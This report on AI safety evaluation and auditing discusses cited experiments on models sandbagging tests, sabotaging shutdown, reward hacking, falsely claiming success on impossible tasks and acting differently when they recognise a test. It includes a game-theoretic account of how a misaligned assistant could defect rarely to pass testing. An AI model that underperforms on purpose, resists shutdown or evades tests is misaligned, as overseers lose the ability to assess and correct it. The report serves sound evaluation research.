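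Chance is a bigger problem with AI systems than with most programs. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 60% of runs of the full environment, and the evaluators count it as still present after a change if they see it in at least 6 of 20 runs. They will almost never be wrong if the true rate stays at 60% or falls to 5%. But if it falls to 35%, they will wrongly conclude about a quarter of the time that the behaviour has gone. Partial effects like this are common, so evaluators should report the rate for each version instead of a yes or no.

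### Deliberate underperformance in DeepSeek R1 and o3

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues investigated several cases of apparent misbehaviour. They did the work in 2026 as part of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Their main tool was the prompt counterfactual, which changes one factor in the prompt or environment and holds the rest constant.

One case concerned sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test. The user gave a model arithmetic questions and said the aim was to determine whether it could be deployed. The model found a rule in a documentation file that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would be trained to remove its knowledge. DeepSeek R1, an openly available reasoning model, can score nearly 100% on these questions, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looks like an attempt to protect itself.

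R1's written reasoning suggested a more mundane explanation, that the model thought the user wanted a low score. It often quoted the user's sentence about deployment and combined it with the rule to reach this conclusion. To test this, the researchers made two new versions that left out the sentence and lengthened the documentation, so that the rule read less like an instruction. One also marked the rule as for developers only. The other moved it to a list of past changes, with a note that it still applied but that models weren't supposed to see it.

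R1's sandbagging rate fell from 60.5% to 6.5% in one version and 4.2% in the other, close to the rate at which it scores that badly by accident. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to 0%. The rule was still in force, so avoiding the training was still a reason to underperform. This makes confusion a much better explanation of R1's behaviour than self-preservation.

Each version altered three things at once, so the changes didn't isolate a single cause. A model may also read "for developers only" as an instruction to ignore the rule, and the note in the other version has some of the same problem.

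When the researchers instead made the more obvious change of adding a sentence saying that they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability, R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning showed that it had noticed the sentence but gave the documentation more weight. Without that reasoning, the result could be mistaken for defiance of a clear request. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a change has altered the model's interpretation as intended, as well as its behaviour.

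The conclusion about o3 is less certain. A researcher behind earlier sandbagging tests of o3 objected that the model had also underperformed without the sentence about deployment, and hadn't underperformed when the rule carried certain other consequences. Confusion alone wouldn't explain this pattern. A MATS author replied that the comparisons between consequences might all have included the confusing sentence, but later accepted that the critic's further results resolved this concern. He also withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, partly because the team couldn't read the model's full reasoning.

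More broadly, the critic worried that some combination of changes will make almost any misbehaviour disappear. The MATS team replied, fairly, that it had developed the changes on R1 and applied them to o3 without searching for ones that worked. But o3 may have more than one reason to underperform, and a change that ends the behaviour in one environment can't rule out a different cause in another.

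Several causes combined in another of the team's cases. Kimi K2.5, an open model, had to improve an email asking investors for money, and found out that the main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, and also removing several other factors lowered it to about 3%. As with the substitute causes in the login example, changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it did once some of the stronger factors were gone.

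### Resistance to shutdown

A similar dispute concerns an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Models had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the fullest version of the experiment, which covered thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

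Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar environment in which the company's researchers varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Gemini complies immediately |
|---|---|
| The shutdown notice arrives partway through the problems | 7% |
| The user also says in advance that Gemini must allow shutdown | 84% |
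| The user gives shutdown priority and explains how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and Gemini learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes after Gemini has finished the problems | 100% |

The clarified instructions also ended resistance in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind concludes that the models couldn't tell whether the user cared more about the problems or the shutdown, and that the environment provides little evidence of a drive to survive. The last row supports this interpretation, because the conflict disappears once the problems are finished.

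These figures count any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The clarified prompt gave shutdown priority and also told the model to keep asking for the next problem. It included the second instruction because some of the apparent resistance had been an attempt to comply, with Gemini doing nothing so that the shutdown could go ahead.

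Palisade replied that it had never claimed to have found a survival drive and that, like Google DeepMind, it attributes much of the behaviour to a drive to complete the task. It added that giving shutdown priority over all other instructions hadn't ended resistance in every model it tested. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than its own prompts, so part of the difference in results comes from the wording. The choice of models probably matters too, because Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4.

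Another critic argued that Google DeepMind had missed the worrying part. On this view, the model recognised that a shutdown would get in the way of its goal, and a clear instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful act that would help a system reach its goals. One of the experimenters replied that wanting to finish a task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment provides no evidence of such a tendency.

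The experiments identify the trigger as a conflict between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown, but they don't show how many other conflicts would have the same effect. Thorstad is right that a single harmless task is weak evidence about what models would do in a catastrophe. He is less convincing when he attributes the problem mainly to Grok 4, because the three most capable models all resisted shutdown until the prompt told them not to.

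### Five principles for designing environments

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, lead authors on the MATS investigations, drew five principles from building more than 20 such environments. For each principle, the table gives examples of environments that fail to meet it.

| Principle | Example of a failure | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is uncertain | A maths tutor with instructions not to reveal an answer refuses to reveal it | Does the model's reasoning immediately point to one explanation? |
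| The behaviour is surprising | A model discloses a company's surveillance work to investors | Would a well-known tendency, such as trained honesty, predict this? |
| The user's intent is clear | A model has to choose between its task and a shutdown | Does the behaviour vanish when the user states the priorities? |
| Nothing nudges the model | A note from an earlier copy of the model tells it to leave a file out of a report, and why | Does the environment supply both the bad action and a reason for it? |
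| The setting is realistic | The code of a guessing game reveals where the answer is stored | Could this happen in the real world? |

Uncertainty and surprise make an environment good practice for investigators, but an auditor often doesn't need them. If a model leaks a customer's data for an obvious and predictable reason, the leak still belongs in the report. The other three principles matter more for audits because they affect whether the result is valid.

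Even so, a claim about ordinary use may need an environment with unclear instructions, since real users often give them. Google DeepMind treats its shutdown result as evidence of a risk of accidents. An auditor who uses such an environment should describe the result as a response to unclear instructions, not as evidence of a hidden goal.

Satisfying all five principles at once is hard. Kroiz and Singh found that current models generally don't misbehave consistently enough unless the environment artificially encourages it. The guessing game meets the second principle because nobody expected the cheating, but fails the fifth because a competent evaluator wouldn't leave the answer in the code. Fixing one fault can introduce another. When the researchers presented the game as casual fun instead of a serious assessment, one model's cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%, but the model was also more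 likely to treat the game as a puzzle with a hidden trick. That probably encouraged cheating, so the true effect of the serious framing may be larger than 20 percentage points.

### Proving that something can happen

A single case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and it can be very simple. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, introduced nine small worlds on chessboard-like grids. In each, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward it can observe. A separate performance measure, hidden from the agent, records whether it also behaved safely.

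In one of these gridworlds, the agent has to reach a goal. The short route crosses a tile that stops the agent half the time. On the longer route, the agent can press a button that disables the tile. The designers want it to take the short route and accept the risk. They tested two learning algorithms, and one learned to press the button while the other went straight to the goal. This shows that an agent can learn to disable its own off switch merely because interruptions reduce its reward, although the second algorithm shows that this isn't inevitable. The environment is so simple that the cause of the button-pressing is hardly in doubt.

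Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the same gridworlds into text and tested four language models on them. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but no goal. In a boat race, the agent is supposed to complete laps but gets a reward for stepping on arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow and scored 12.66 on the hidden measure, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.42.

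Çağatan and Zhao then told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a related model, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the Thinking model's score without that instruction. They conclude that the missing goal isn't the main cause of such failures. Their results don't fully support this, because the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and the remaining gap may reflect a difference in skill as much as reward hacking.

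A good safety score can be misleading too. In the off-switch world, the Thinking model scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, far more than the GPT models, and by score alone it looked like the safest of the four. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked into the tile, and after the shutdown it concluded that it must have picked the object up. It didn't resist interruption, but only because it didn't know what the tile did.

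Small worlds also let researchers study training, which outsiders can't easily do with the leading models. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden reward grew. The models quickly settled on strategies that earned some reward and stopped exploring before they found the safe ones. More varied prompts and larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, didn't solve this.

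Some behaviours may be impossible to reproduce in a small simulated world. The forum post *Sketching out a minimum environment to demonstrate the Treacherous Turn* proposes a simulated world for testing whether an AI would cooperate until it was strong enough to defeat its overseers. The AI must be able to copy and modify itself, compete for limited resources and be unable to tell that the world is artificial. A commenter objected that any AI clever enough to plan such a betrayal would need to have learned from a vast amount of human writing, and would therefore know that the world wasn't real. The author had the more modest aim of showing only that some agent would betray its overseers. Nobody seems to have built the environment.

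### What a small case leaves out

A small case can't show how often a behaviour occurs in use. R1's rate of 60.5% comes from an environment that researchers chose because models misbehave in it. At that rate, R1 would sandbag in about six conversations per million if one in 100,000 contained a similar conflict, and in about 60 if such conflicts were ten times as common. The experiment doesn't measure how common they are.

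A minimal working example also cannot show the best a system can do, because the tools, notes and files that evaluators remove to isolate a cause may be what the system needs for a hard task.

Simplifying a test also risks removing something that mattered. Game-theoretic work on AI evaluation uses the idea of a "simplest accurate-enough model", the simplest description of a situation that still predicts the answer to a given question well enough. Suppose Alice pays Bob to deliver a parcel, and he gains 10 by delivering it and 25 by throwing it away. A model with only these facts predicts that he will throw it away. Adding that he might laugh while doing so wouldn't change the prediction, but adding that Alice is his mother could, even though that detail looks just as easy to leave out.

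How simple the model can be depends on the question. A gridworld is accurate enough to show that training on a reward can lead an agent to disable an off switch, but not to predict whether a company's coding assistant will do so, because the assistant has instructions, a training history and many more possible actions. For some questions, even the simplest model that is accurate enough may be too complicated to build or study.

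Delta debugging searches for the smallest case that still produces the behaviour, not for this kind of model, and the reason for the behaviour can change along the way. In the login example, the system might at first delete the test because no honest repair can pass. Once the project's history and style guide are removed, it might delete the test because it treats the task as a tidy-up. The action would be the same, but a fix for one cause might not work for the other.

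Evaluators can guard against this by reading the system's reasoning at each stage and testing the suspected cause in the full environment. If removing the faulty test from the full environment also ends the behaviour, the small case has probably preserved the cause. This becomes harder as models improve, because a more capable model may respond to more details of its situation, including signs that it is in a test.

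### Small cases in an auditor's report

Despite these limits, a small case that readers can run is some of the best evidence an auditor can provide. If a report includes the prompts, files, model version, harness and number of runs, the developer can reproduce the behaviour and other researchers can test rival explanations. Readers who are told only that a model "sometimes resists shutdown" have to trust the auditor's judgement. Google DeepMind began its investigation before Palisade had released its code, so its researchers had to reconstruct the environment from published transcripts. Once they had Palisade's prompts, they could run them and learn that the wording accounted for part of the disagreement.

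The report should also include the versions in which the behaviour disappeared, with the rate for each. If a behaviour never occurs in 1,000 runs, its true rate in that environment could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Auditors should say how many environments they tried before they found the behaviour. Palisade's researchers acknowledge that a determined search could probably produce almost any moderately complex behaviour. They say they found shutdown resistance on roughly their second attempt. Readers should take a result found that quickly more seriously than one that took 500 attempts, although for some risks even a result that took 500 attempts would matter.

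A developer can easily fix a small test case without solving the underlying problem, for instance by adding one sentence to the system prompt. To check for this, auditors can withhold several variants of the case and run them after the developer reports a fix. If the behaviour no longer appears in the published case but persists in the variants, the developer has probably fixed only the published case.

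## How a model's recognition of a test changes the result

Withheld variants are of little use if the model recognises them as tests and behaves differently for that reason. Most safety testing relies on inferring how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in the test. If a model declines 95 of 100 harmful requests from evaluators, readers assume that it would decline about 95% of similar requests from customers. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars carried software that detected a test and switched to a low-emissions mode, so the readings were accurate only for cars under test.

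Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or apparent recognition, that it is being tested. It mainly casts doubt on low scores in capability tests and on good behaviour in safety tests.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluators usually have another model search a model's written reasoning for remarks that the task looks like a test, and count those remarks. The count can miss cases where the model recognises the test without mentioning it, and it can include cases where the model mentions the test but doesn't change its answer.

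A model may mention the possibility of a test less often even as it gets better at recognizing tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified test contexts 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Anyone who saw only the unprompted rates would think the newer model was less aware. Asking the model can also mislead, because the question may introduce a possibility that played no part in its original answer.

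Researchers would like to detect from a model's internal activity whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier of that activity, could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would score the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information that distinguishes the prompts, but not that the models have concluded anything about a test.

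Donnelly and colleagues checked whether such methods work on individual prompts, which requires knowing when the model has recognised a test. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it further to keep using the symbol but not mention tests in its reasoning. Using the symbol as ground truth, they evaluated ten probes and two other families of methods, and none could predict it reliably.

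With no special instructions, however, the trained model added the symbol to 91% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to none on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, although 14% of the original model's HarmBench answers had mentioned that the request might be an evaluation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about exam questions than about safety tests.

### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

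In April 2026 Apollo Research reported on whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag. It gave the model questions in a context where a high score might block the model's release or lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI's system card, the model answered every question correctly on two sets and 99.6% on a third, where it had a reason to score below 50%. On that set, 52% of samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test, and in some it identified the test as one for sandbagging. The control samples, which gave the model no reason to score badly, showed no such signs.

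The result shows that GPT-5.5 has the knowledge these questions require and that the threat didn't lower its scores. Apollo Research's tests can also catch sandbagging. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any task of this type.

What GPT-5.5 would do if it believed the threat is less clear, but the other 48% of samples offer some evidence. Even if all the wrong answers came from those samples, the model would have scored about 99.2% on them (1 − 0.4/48, assuming every sample has the same number of questions). GPT-5.5 therefore did about as well when it gave no clear sign of suspecting a test. This would be very reassuring if models always mentioned their suspicions, but AISI's figures for Opus 4.6 suggest that they often don't.

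The controls don't resolve the question either. Removing the threat also removed the signs of awareness, so the model probably recognized the test because of the threat. A more informative control would keep the threat and make the rest of the scenario more believable. OpenAI seems right to treat the scores as reassuring but interpret them cautiously because of the model's awareness.

Across all of Apollo's tests, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples showed moderate or stronger awareness of being tested, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5 still falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

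A model's awareness that it is being tested can also prevent an assessor from reaching any conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises other sources, Apollo declined because the model was so aware of being tested that Apollo couldn't properly assess its alignment.

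### Behaviour with and without awareness

The most direct way to measure how test awareness affects a model's behaviour is to change that awareness and rerun the test. Anthropic does this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity while it runs.

Anthropic's system card describes Opus 4.6 as having about as little misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.5. But a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that when Anthropic suppressed a pattern that separates tests from conversations, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 normally did, though less often than the older Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other patterns had much smaller effects. The comparison is uneven because Anthropic left the older models' awareness of tests intact, and suppressing it might have made them misbehave more too.

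Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested mostly made it cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's two explanations. The first is that the model would be more helpful to criminals in real use than in tests. The second is that wondering whether it is being tested is part of how the model spots misuse, and that it would do the same with a real criminal. If the second is right, suppressing this awareness disables a working safeguard and makes the model look worse than it is.

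An experiment on another model gives the second explanation some support. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity in sentences that don't mention a test. Mentions of a test almost disappeared, and the model refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it wouldn't have mentioned a test without the intervention. Fixing random neurons had little effect on the mentions.

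The missing remarks about testing explained only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from suppressing the neurons' direct contribution to refusing, since refusals partly recovered when Feng and colleagues preserved that contribution and suppressed the neurons' other effects. Steering can therefore weaken a model's refusals directly, as well as by reducing its awareness of being tested. A reduction in unspoken awareness may explain some of the remaining fall, but the experiment doesn't establish how much.

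Suppressing test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, again increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an independent guide to Anthropic's results. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 normally did.

*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* compares prompts labelled as tests with prompts labelled as ordinary use across six models. The models refused 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often on the test prompts, but those prompts may also have been more blatantly harmful. An earlier part of the work avoids this problem by adding a notice that safety researchers would review the response. With the notice, Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmful requests about 34 points less often, while Qwen3-235B refused them 22 points more often. In the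 runs used for this comparison, neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning.

No standard correction for awareness will work, because its effects run in opposite directions. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* suggests that one reason a model might become more compliant is that a test may appear to have no real consequences. Opus 4.7 may also have taken the researchers' involvement as permission. If so, the notice did more than reveal a test.

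### Testing as a game

Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluators should analyse testing as a game, a situation in which each player's best move depends on what the other does. This analysis applies to any AI system that behaves as if it were choosing its moves to reach a goal, even if the system has no desires or consciousness.

In their example, the players are a company and its new coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it detects no bad behaviour. Users then give the assistant 10,000 tasks. On each test or task, the assistant either complies by writing secure code or defects by writing code with a vulnerability. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means it prefers to defect once released.

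A misaligned assistant gets a payoff of 0 if the company doesn't release it. After release, it gets 1 for each task on which it defects and a smaller amount, u, for each task on which it complies. The company's rule is fixed in this example. In a simpler version with one test and one use, the company gets 1 if the released assistant complies, −1 if it defects and 0 if there is no release.

If the assistant can't tell tests from use, it has to defect at the same rate p in both. Its expected pay-off is the chance of passing every test multiplied by what it gains after release:

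(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000 × [p + (1 − p)u].

With u = 0, the best rate is p = 1/1001. The table compares this with an assistant that doesn't plan at all and one that always recognises a test:

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all tests | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Average defections after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a random 1% of inputs | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
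| Can't recognise tests and chooses the best rate | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The same perfect score is therefore overwhelming evidence of safety in the top row and no evidence in the bottom row. In the middle row, running 10,000 tests would lower the best rate to about 1 in 10,000. More tests would limit the harm without making detection more likely, because the assistant would still pass 37% of the time but would defect only about once after release.

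The middle row is sensitive to u. If the assistant values complying after release more than about a thousandth as much as defecting, the formula's maximum is at p = 0, so the assistant never defects. The tests then provide no evidence about its alignment, but they still keep its behaviour safe.

Real systems would probably recognise some tests and miss others. Kovařík and colleagues show that extra tests may then help or add nothing, depending on whether the clearest clues appear in tests or in use. If some situations could only occur in real use, good behaviour everywhere else may not show how the system would behave in them, however many tests the company runs. The company also has to notice harm when it occurs, since test results leave out any vulnerability that reviewers miss.

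These numbers are illustrative and don't predict any real assistant's behaviour. The evidence that current models plan this way is mixed, and DeepSeek R1's apparent sandbagging turned out to be mostly confusion about its instructions. But selection can produce the same pattern without planning. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to remove fast-replicating digital organisms by checking replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all other episodes. Training could similarly favour models that behave well only where a grader is likely to look.

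### Whether more capable models are harder to predict

A related argument is that testing becomes less accurate as systems become more capable, because more capable systems respond to more features of their situation and a test has to reproduce all of them. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give over a million combinations.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* covers 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and finds that their internal distinction between tests and use grows steadily with size. Training also has an effect. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The version with more training mentioned tests nearly twice as often.

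A model can also notice a feature without changing its behaviour. Whether a weak model repairs the login page may depend on how the request is worded, whereas a strong model may understand every wording and repair the page each time. The strong model's success is then easier to predict, even though it has taken in more about the situation. The million combinations matter only if many of them lead to different behaviour.

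The argument is therefore more convincing for propensities than for capabilities. Whether a system helps with a suspicious request can reasonably depend on who is asking, why, and what might happen next, and a more capable system can pick up more of those details. None of these studies checked the argument directly by comparing behaviour in tests and in use across models of increasing ability.

### Realistic tests and cases from real use

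The main response to awareness is to make tests harder to distinguish from use. A simple calculation shows what this can achieve. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share a of test conversations and a share b of real ones, and that suspicion raises its refusal rate from r₀ to r₁ in both settings. The test then overstates refusals in use by

(a − b)(r₁ − r₀).

If a model suspects a test in 50% of test conversations and 10% of real ones, and suspicion raises refusals from 70% to 90%, the test overstates refusals by 8 points. To remove the error, evaluators need to make the two rates of suspicion equal, which is easier than eliminating suspicion from the test. Models sometimes suspect tests in real use too. Qwen3.5-27B raised the possibility of an evaluation in 9.5% of its responses to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, not far below its 14% on HarmBench. Ivanov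 argues that suspicion in real use is an acceptable by-product if it makes tests more informative.

UK AISI has extended Petri, an open-source testing tool, to simulate realistic settings for alignment tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Longterm Wiki reports that a filter for unrealistic tests in Petri 2.0 reduced test awareness by 47.3%. Ivanov found that Petri's measures work well at reducing how often models say they are being tested, but the results looked less favourable when models were asked to classify transcripts as tests or real use. A drop in how often models mention being tested is therefore weak evidence on its own that a test has become realistic.

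Adding detail to a scenario may not keep a model from recognizing a test if the task itself is odd. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. A scenario with years of convincing emails from an invented company would still look like a test if the company asked its assistant to do something no company would want.

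Evaluators can build tests from real tasks instead of inventing them. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took anonymised conversations between users and GPT-5.4 Thinking, replaced the last reply with one from GPT-5.5 and had software label the new replies. It applied a similar method to coding work by its own staff and found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than its predecessor in most categories, with no evidence of severe misalignment. Longterm Wiki describes awareness of being tested as "far lower" in OpenAI's tests of this kind.

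This method also has gaps. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of requests changes over time and that it is hard to recreate the full context of a conversation. GPT-5.5 also had to continue from its predecessor's replies, so the test doesn't show how a conversation would have gone if GPT-5.5 had handled it from the start. Dangerous situations are also rare in the records. If one conversation in a million contains a relevant opportunity for harm, evaluators would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one such conversation.

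Critics of this approach object that tests can never be fully realistic. Evaluators can't give a system real control over a power station to find out whether it would misuse that control, and a convincing imitation may become harder to build as models learn more about the world. Kovařík and colleagues leave open whether AI will improve faster at helping to build realistic tests or at recognising them.

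Partly realistic tests are still useful for measuring average behaviour, because they reduce the error even if they don't remove it. They protect much less against rare acts with severe consequences, since a system could behave the same way in every situation that evaluators can imitate and differently in one that they can't. For those risks, a clean test record is a poor substitute for limiting what the system can access and monitoring it in use.

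## What auditors need to see: access to the model, to information and enough time

Auditors can't tell from a model's answers whether its developer monitors it properly. To find out, they need to see the monitoring records and talk to the people who respond to the alarms. To answer other questions, they need to look inside the model or just need more time.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can send inputs to the system and see its outputs. This lets them test whether an unreleased system can repair the login page, which outsiders with no access can't do.

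Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. Suppose a model answers a certain request with a particular dangerous phrase once in 10,000 times. Black-box auditors would have to send the request about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the phrase. If auditors can look up the probabilities of the phrase's tokens t₁ to tₙ, they can calculate the rate directly:

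P(phrase) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

This works for short, fixed answers. It is little help with a break-in, which can succeed in countless ways.

White-box access lets auditors see everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal activity and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. They can also fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Black-box auditors can only compare the answers the model gives to users who say they are conservative or liberal, while white-box auditors can also train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably can't tailor its answers to the two groups either.

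The example is a little optimistic. A classifier may fail because it is too simple to find the pattern, and even if it succeeds, the user's politics may not affect the model's answers. Altering the pattern and checking whether the answers change, as Anthropic did with test awareness, would be more convincing.

Casper and colleagues call access to documents, code, training data, internal test results and similar information "outside-the-box" access. Auditors can use training data to determine whether a model was trained on a test's answers. When OpenAI suspected that rivals' models had seen SWE-bench solutions, it had to prompt the models to reproduce them, whereas an auditor with the training data could have searched it for the solutions.

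Staff can explain what documents leave out, such as why a team dropped a test or which records are worth requesting. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Reading a developer's reasoning closely can also expose weak arguments that testing the model would not reveal. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size and questions in a survey of model use.

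### The case against black-box audits

As of January 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had been black-box, with a little extra documentation. Casper and colleagues argue that such audits miss too much, mainly because auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. For example, a model with a backdoor misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. Auditors with access to gradients can steer the search towards promising inputs, although this doesn't guarantee success.

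White-box auditors can also disturb the model's internal activity directly instead of searching for an input that makes it fail. Some failures are easier to trigger this way, so auditors can be more confident in a model that still behaves well. But a failure found this way is harder to interpret, because real inputs might never put the model in that state.

With black-box access, auditors also can't tell which part of a system produced a result. If a filter blocks every dangerous answer, they don't know what the model would say to someone who got past it. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

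Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on openly available models and then transferring the attacks. This shows how powerful white-box methods are, but it also means that auditors with only black-box access can get some of their benefit.

The paper makes a strong case that auditors with more access can find more problems. It is less clear how much they will find in practice, because many of the methods are immature. None of the ten probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried reliably detected when a model had recognised a test. Deeper access also adds little when a black-box test has already shown that a system can do something, such as break into an unfamiliar machine. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access, but the technical argument doesn't depend on their interests.

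### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below. The table shows which false negatives (dangerous capabilities that a test fails to detect) each level can help remove.

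| Level | Main additions | False negatives it can help remove |
|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box | A version without safety training, filters that auditors can switch off, the model's written reasoning, the system prompt, at least 20 business days | The model refused, a filter blocked it, or the evaluators had no time to fix a faulty test |
| AL2: grey-box | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, details of tools and internal tests | Safety training hid the ability, the behaviour was too rare to appear in samples, or the test used poor settings |
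| AL3: white-box | Weights and internal activity, full internal test reports, details of the training data, more than 20 business days | The model underperformed on purpose, or the behaviour depends on a trigger that no tester tried |

Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box if auditors supply only their own examples. A report that mentions "grey-box access" should therefore list what the auditors could do. Charnock and colleagues also describe AL1 as basic, but it includes more time than many outside evaluators have had. For example, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

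Extra access of one kind can only partly make up for a lack of another. Seeing token probabilities saves auditors time because they need fewer samples. But a complete set of documents probably won't reveal a backdoor, and auditors who have only a week can't read thousands of pages.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability and AL3 for the largest jumps or for audits that decide whether a model is released. This scheme is somewhat circular, since the audit is supposed to help establish how large the jump is. A developer that expects a small improvement will choose the level least likely to reveal a larger one. Starting at AL2 for any new leading model would reduce this problem, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide AL2 safely.

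Under the European Union's code of practice, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most evaluations, at least 20 business days counts as appropriate. Depending on the risk and the method, evaluation teams should also get material such as the system prompt, training data and past test results. For monitoring after release, evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safety measures, along with the model's written reasoning.

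The code describes "appropriate" practice as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, without specifying the access each requires. Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as matching AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently. For example, the code requires that evaluators have the less protected version after release, and they infer that evaluators should also have it before release.

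### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

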